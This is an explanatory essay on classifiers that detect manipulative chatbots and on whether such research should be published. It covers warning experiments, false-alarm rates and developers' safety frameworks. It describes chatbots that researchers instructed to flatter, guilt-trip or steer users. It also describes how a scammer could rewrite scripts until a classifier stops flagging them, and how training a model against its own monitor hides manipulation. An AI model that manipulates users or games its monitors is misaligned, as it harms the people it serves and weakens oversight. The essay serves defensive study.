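A trained classifier might do better, since the best ones reach a kappa of 0.46 on film dialogues. But that score is for a yes-or-no question, while DISARM must also identify one of 17 tactics and one of five hidden aims.

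The researchers also deliberately made the chatbot's manipulation subtle, because people interviewed about an early version had often recognized it without help and had little reason to read the labels. Warnings may add little in practice for the same reason, since the crude guilt trips that are easiest for a classifier to detect are probably also the easiest for people to notice.

An early proposal for automatic warnings, by Wilczyński and colleagues, depended on similar inside information. They proposed a "Manipulation Fuse", a classifier that checks a language model's output and either blocks it or shows a warning. They tested several language models in this role on 140 quiz hints, 20 meant to be truthful and 120 meant to mislead. Human labellers judged that only 72 of the 120 misleading attempts had succeeded.

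GPT-4 caught all 72 misleading hints, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, caught 93% of them. Both classifiers were given each hint along with the request behind it. Some of the requests were openly for a false hint, so the classifiers could partly infer the answer from the request. A person talking to a manipulative chatbot usually can't see its instructions, and an app on that person's phone usually can't access them either.

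The labellers judged that about a third of the hints these two models flagged were not misleading. Most of these false alarms were failed attempts to mislead, such as a hint that came with an admission that it was false. On the truthful hints, each model made only two mistakes in 40 judgements. That is encouraging, but the question was whether a hint contained false or misleading information, and a guilt trip can be manipulative without containing either. The quiz players never saw the classifiers' warnings, so the test also can't show whether the warnings would have helped them.

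### Warnings from a live classifier

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings from a working classifier. Their system, AI Watchdog, shows an animated dog beside a chat window. After each chatbot reply, a classifier based on the open model Llama-3.3-70B checks the reply and the user's message for five manipulative patterns. If it detects one, the dog barks, and the user sees the name of the suspected pattern and a prompt to think about the reply.

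The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. At ten of the 28 turns, the researchers instructed the chatbot to use one of the patterns:

- flattering the user
- favouring a brand
- claiming human experiences
- slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised
- encouraging something harmful

After each of these turns, the participant made a choice, and the researchers counted how often participants chose what the chatbot favored. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than another hotel nearby.

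| What participants got | Went along with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| A warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| A warning they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

People followed the chatbot significantly less often when they saw a warning they could dismiss. The researchers had expected the warning that required a written answer to work best, but the group that saw it did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. With about 30 people per group, the experiment was too small to show whether requiring a written answer made the warning less effective.

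Two other groups learned about the five patterns before they started, and one of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Neither briefing significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. This experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that publishing a list of tactics protects its readers, though a longer course might do more.

The warnings changed people's choices without making them more likely to report manipulation. Participants could flag any reply they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and reported awareness didn't differ significantly between the groups. People flagged flattery only 4% of the time and went along with the chatbot in 77% of those cases. Some of those who saw a warning may have thought there was no need to flag the reply as well.

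It is less clear that everyone who rejected a suggestion was better off. In the flattery turns, for example, the chatbot complimented the user and then made an ordinary suggestion, which might have been good. The hotel choice is a better test, because following the chatbot meant paying more for a hotel with lower ratings. An average over all ten choices can't distinguish people who avoided bad advice from people who had become wary of any advice.

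AI Watchdog also had an easier task than an app for everyday use would have. More than a third of the chatbot's turns were meant to be manipulative, and they followed five patterns that the researchers had defined in advance for the classifier. When the two lead researchers checked a sample without seeing the script, they agreed on which replies were manipulative with a kappa of 0.78, far above the agreement on film dialogues. The result shows that live warnings can affect people's choices, but it gives little evidence of how well the classifier would work when manipulation is less clear-cut or much rarer.

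### Most warnings would be false

The next table shows how many warnings different classifiers would give if 100 of 10,000 conversations were manipulative. For GPT-4 Turbo, it uses the model's 68.2% recall on *MentalManip* and its 34.7% false positive rate on the larger of the two tests with innocent dialogues.

The other rows use results for the models that Gao and colleagues trained with MentalMAD.

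| Classifier and test dialogues | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, films | 68 | 3,435 | 1.9% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, films | 90 | 4,620 | 1.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, web videos | 83 | 2,288 | 3.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, courtrooms | 80 | 367 | 18% |

The web videos are the closest of these to everyday conversation, and on them the best classifier would still give about 28 false warnings for every correct one. The courtroom result is much better, but it comes from only 81 innocent exchanges. The model wrongly flagged three of them, so its actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Gao and colleagues trained the model on courtroom exchanges, so it might do worse on a sales call.

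Ordinary conversations should cause fewer false alarms than the suspicious-looking innocent dialogues in the film and web video datasets. If Phi-3.5-Mini's false positive rate were ten times lower in everyday use, at 2.3%, it would give 229 false warnings and 83 correct ones, so about a quarter of its warnings would be right.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of the warnings to be right. A developer could lower the rate by showing a warning only when the classifier's confidence score is very high, but the app would then miss more manipulation.

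Checking every reply separately, as AI Watchdog does, gives a classifier more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 2% of innocent replies and its errors are independent, an innocent conversation with ten replies has an 18% chance of at least one false warning (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

The share of correct warnings depends as much on where people use the app as on the classifier. If Phi-3.5-Mini had the same error rates as it did on web videos, half of its warnings would be correct when about 22% of conversations were manipulative. That percentage is far too high for chats with friends, but it could be realistic for unexpected calls from people who claim to work for the user's bank. An app that ran only during such calls would give fewer false warnings overall, and a larger share of its warnings would be correct.

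### What false alarms might do

Everyone in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment didn't measure how false warnings would affect people's trust in an honest one. If a warning makes people resist whatever they read next, false warnings could stop them from following good advice.

Warnings may have this kind of side effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which false alerts from a monitoring system led people away from accurate information. In the *DISARM* experiment, participants also rated AI assistants in general, before the conversation and again after learning the truth about the chatbot. The belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale among people who had seen labels, and by 0.06 points among those who hadn't. Some of that caution may be healthy, but it extended to assistants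 that hadn't manipulated anyone.

People might instead learn to ignore the warnings. Research on computer security has found that repeated warnings lose their effect, although changing their appearance can slow this down. With 28 false warnings for every correct one, users could have good reason to stop paying attention. The app would then do little harm to honest conversations but would also fail to protect people in manipulative ones.

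To find out which of these happens, researchers could add an honest chatbot to the DISARM experiment and take the labels from a real classifier. They would need to measure how often people reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice. A group that saw the same number of labels on randomly chosen replies would show whether the classifier adds anything to a general warning. The experiment should also last for weeks, because a single session can't show whether people get used to the labels.

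Until classifiers improve, the wording of a warning can limit the damage from false alarms. Gao and colleagues recommend using manipulation detectors to support people's decisions, under human oversight, rather than to make them. If a caller claiming to be from a bank seems suspicious, the warning could suggest hanging up and ringing the bank on its official number. This would stop a scammer from keeping up the pressure, and a false alarm would delay an honest caller by a few minutes.

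## Whether protective use can be separated from harmful use

The same classifier can run in an app that warns people about scam calls and in a program that rewrites a scammer's script until no warning appears. Nobody knows how to build a classifier that works only for the app. But researchers can choose what they publish, and developers can choose which classifiers and test data to keep out of training.

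### What researchers publish now

Wang and colleagues warn that scammers could misuse *MentalManip* and call it crucial to address such risks, but they set no conditions in their ethics section on who may use the data. They have published the dialogues, the code and the full list of 175 key phrases on GitHub. Akbulut and colleagues have also published materials from their experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, keeps most of the transcripts from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 persuasion experiments private.

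| Resource | What outsiders can get | What it offers a persuader |
|---|---|---|
| *MentalManip* | Labelled film dialogues, key phrases and code | Examples of tactics, with no evidence that they work on real people |
| Akbulut and colleagues' experiments | Testing protocols and study materials | A way to measure which chatbot changes people's minds most |
| Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments | Few of the transcripts | Conversations marked with their effect on the listener |

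The resource that records which conversations worked is the most restricted of these. That fits the evidence on what makes models more persuasive, but three cases are too few to show that researchers generally restrict this kind of data most.

A licence could limit a dataset to non-commercial research. This might stop the subscription company from using the data in its chatbot, since the company can be sued, but it would hardly deter a scammer, who is already breaking the law. Researchers could instead require people to give their name and institution before downloading the data. This would put off more scammers, but if a single copy leaked, people could get the data without registering.

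### Two principles for deciding

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) argue that society can reduce risk by influencing the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. They call this principle differential technology development. The risk-reducing technologies include safety technologies, which make a risky technology safer, and defensive technologies, which protect people from its use by others. A manipulation classifier can serve as a safety technology when a developer trains a chatbot against it, and as a defensive technology in an app that warns people about manipulation.

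The principle is easiest to apply when the protective and harmful technologies are separate. A manipulation classifier is often both, so researchers can't follow the principle simply by building classifiers faster. It is easier to apply to the work around classifiers. Private test sets and studies of how to word warnings mostly help defenders, while a large collection of conversations ranked by how well they persuaded people would help persuaders at least as much as defenders.

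Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether a particular publication would help attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether defenders can find a fix and get people to adopt it. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the software's maker can write a patch and users can install it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming that their publications will work the same way.

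Manipulation exploits people's guilt, trust and haste, and nobody can remove those vulnerabilities. A developer can train the classifier on newly discovered evasions, but the persuader can then look for others.

### A taxonomy, a corpus and a classifier

Almost anyone who wants a list of manipulative tactics can already find one. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from the work of George Simon, who wrote a popular book on dealing with manipulative people. Scammers could already read that book, whereas researchers benefit from a shared taxonomy because it lets them compare results. Publication can't be undone, which matters little for an ordinary list but would matter more for one that ranked tactics by their measured effect on different kinds of people.

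A labelled corpus is harder to replace. A language model can write guilt trips on request, but *MentalManip* also contains more than 13,000 annotations by 17 students. Researchers without a company's budget would struggle to collect that many, and they probably gain more from the release than a persuader does.

Keeping a trained classifier private would achieve little once its labelled corpus is public. Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments on three workstation graphics cards, and the small RoBERTa-base model did nearly as well as the much larger Llama-2-13B. Anyone with similar equipment can therefore use the corpus to train a comparable classifier and practise evading it.

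The release also makes the test data less reliable. Wang and colleagues randomly divided their dialogues into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. All of them are now online, where later language models may have trained on them, so a high score on the test dialogues could partly reflect memorization. A set of test dialogues is therefore the part of a corpus most worth withholding, and researchers have to set it aside before the release because they can't retrieve it later.

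The balance shifts for a live classifier that a bank or phone company trains on recent scams and keeps updating. Scammers don't have it, and if they did, its main use to them would be testing scripts without limit. If each rewrite of a script had a 10% chance of avoiding a warning, then before the scammer called anyone, a program could try 22 rewrites and have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²) of finding at least one that gets through.

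If the classifier runs on the company's servers, the company can limit how many texts each account may check and return a warning instead of a precise score. It can also investigate an account that submits 22 versions of the same script, or cut off access. The company can do none of this after it has published the classifier's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

If the classifier runs on a server, the people it is supposed to protect would have to send their private conversations to a company. Running it on the phone avoids this but lets a scammer copy it. One compromise is to put a simple classifier on the phone and keep a stronger one on a server for calls that the user chooses to submit. The scammer could still evade the simple one, but would have less opportunity to practise against the stronger one.

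### Separation inside a company

The subscription company faces a similar problem internally. It could split one labelled dataset in half to build one classifier for training its chatbot and another for checking the result, but both would probably miss the same kinds of manipulation. A better check would use different conversations, labelled by different people, and keep those labels from the team training the chatbot.

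Even a well-separated classifier is less useful if the company uses it to choose between chatbots. Suppose 20 versions of a chatbot each manipulate people in 10% of conversations, and the company tests 400 conversations from each. Even if the classifier made no mistakes, the version with the lowest measured rate would typically score about 7%, by luck. The company could correct for this by testing a fresh sample from that version. But real classifiers make mistakes, and choosing the lowest score also favours versions whose manipulation is worded in ways the classifier misses. It would be safer for a separate team to run the held-out classifier once, on the version the company intends to release.

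Studies with human participants are a more independent check. Google DeepMind has documented this approach in the most detail. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro covers harmful manipulation, and Akbulut and colleagues later published the methods behind its manipulation results, along with new findings on how often the model used manipulative cues. Other developers could run similar studies, but recruiting thousands of people for every update would be impractical.

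In a post about the research, Google DeepMind (2026) says that measuring both the frequency and the success of manipulation can help it "build more targeted mitigations". That is a sensible use of the results, but it could undermine part of the test. If the company trained Gemini against the language model that counts cues, a lower count would no longer be independent evidence of improvement. The measurements of people's beliefs and decisions would still be independent evidence, unless the company had trained on those too.

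Other developers also report on manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes it in an assessment of dual-use capabilities, along with cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI relies more on monitoring after release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, lists classifiers, human review and investigations among its tools for monitoring released models.

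Neither Google's nor OpenAI's published rules on manipulation require a held-out classifier or separate data for training and testing. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when a model reaches a dangerous capability level, the company develops safeguards, such as further safety training, and tests them with automated evaluations and simulated attacks. Google could follow this process and still use the same classifier for both training and evaluation. Requiring companies to disclose which classifiers had influenced training would make the reported scores much easier to interpret, and the disclosure would take little work.

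### Rules that create demand for measurement

Google's framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) announced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Version 3.1, which was published on 17 April 2026 and which Google DeepMind still listed as the latest in July, keeps this level but labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the change is likely to cause additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI.

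A cue classifier can't establish any of this, because the threshold concerns what happens to people. The rule therefore creates demand for experiments like the one Akbulut and colleagues ran. It also leaves out most everyday manipulation, because the threshold is about someone misusing a model to cause large-scale harm. A chatbot that learns to guilt-trip subscribers would almost certainly fall below it. In version 3.1, Google added lower thresholds for significant but less severe harm from some other risks, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

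For a model that reaches the manipulation level, Google recommends security strong enough to protect its weights from insiders and well-resourced criminals. It argues against stronger security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning is plausible for a propaganda campaign that journalists can expose, but weaker for private conversations, where outsiders may never see the manipulation. The DISARM experiment also found that learning about manipulation afterwards doesn't fully undo its effect.

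Google's retesting rules could also miss a change in how persuasive a model is. After a model's first release, the company repeats the full assessment only if a new version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier case for releasing it. To decide, it considers factors such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and it may run a lighter set of safety tests. An ordinary update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more persuasive while its size stayed about the same. A similar change in Gemini might not show up on general benchmarks, so the lighter tests would need to measure persuasion.

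The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a more public source of demand. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the Code, like the Act, defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. A signatory therefore can't rely only on counting tactics such as guilt trips.

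OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the Code. It describes three tiers of risk each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The Code has also led OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk, but the company has not yet published tiers or a threshold for it and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better response than evaluation beforehand, particularly for influence operations.

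OpenAI's argument is strong when the manipulator is a user. Someone running fake political accounts may request hundreds of similar messages, and this pattern appears only after release. But if the chatbot itself has learned to mislead people, its users are behaving normally and many of them will be satisfied with its replies. Monitors would have to examine the chatbot's behaviour as well as the users' to catch this, and a developer can start examining the chatbot before release.

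OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, originally included persuasion as a tracked category. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved persuasion out of that policy, which now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement which of these conditions persuasion fails to meet. The last one is a likely candidate, since persuasion usually takes time and people can change their minds back.

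OpenAI chose instead to address persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would enforce such limits through its terms of service and monitor released models for violations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI no longer listed persuasion even among its research categories, which cover risks it is still learning to measure.

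A rule about behaviour can cover cases that a threshold for severe harm leaves out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* describes a later revision of the Model Spec organized around five values, including honesty and helping people act for themselves. The subscription chatbot would violate both if it hid the free plan. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover persuasion, so no score on a persuasion test triggers its safeguards. This may change again, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

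### Whether restriction hurts defenders more

Critics of restriction can argue that persuaders do well using their own sales records, while defenders depend on research data. A university researcher has no such records, and a consumer group may not be able to afford even a few thousand labels. Harmful examples can also be useful for protection, as in Li and colleagues' safety training against gaslighting. If companies decide who gets access, they may refuse the researchers most likely to criticize them.

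This objection is convincing for taxonomies and most labelled dialogues, because a persuader would learn little from them that a language model couldn't provide. It is weaker for test sets and live classifiers, because defenders are also worse off when these become public. An auditor mostly needs a trustworthy result, which doesn't require having a copy of the test.

An independent body could hold a private test set, run companies' chatbots on it and publish the overall results. It would have to limit how often each company could submit a chatbot and withhold verdicts on individual replies, or companies could tune their chatbots to the test. Outsiders couldn't examine the test's mistakes, which matters because people often disagree about the labels. The body could reduce this problem by replacing some test items each year and publishing the old ones.

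Transcripts that record how much each listener's belief changed are the hardest case, because they are useful both to persuaders and to researchers testing classifiers. The institution that holds the transcripts could let outside researchers test their classifiers without releasing the conversations. It would run the classifiers itself and return only summary figures, such as the share of the most persuasive conversations that each classifier flagged.
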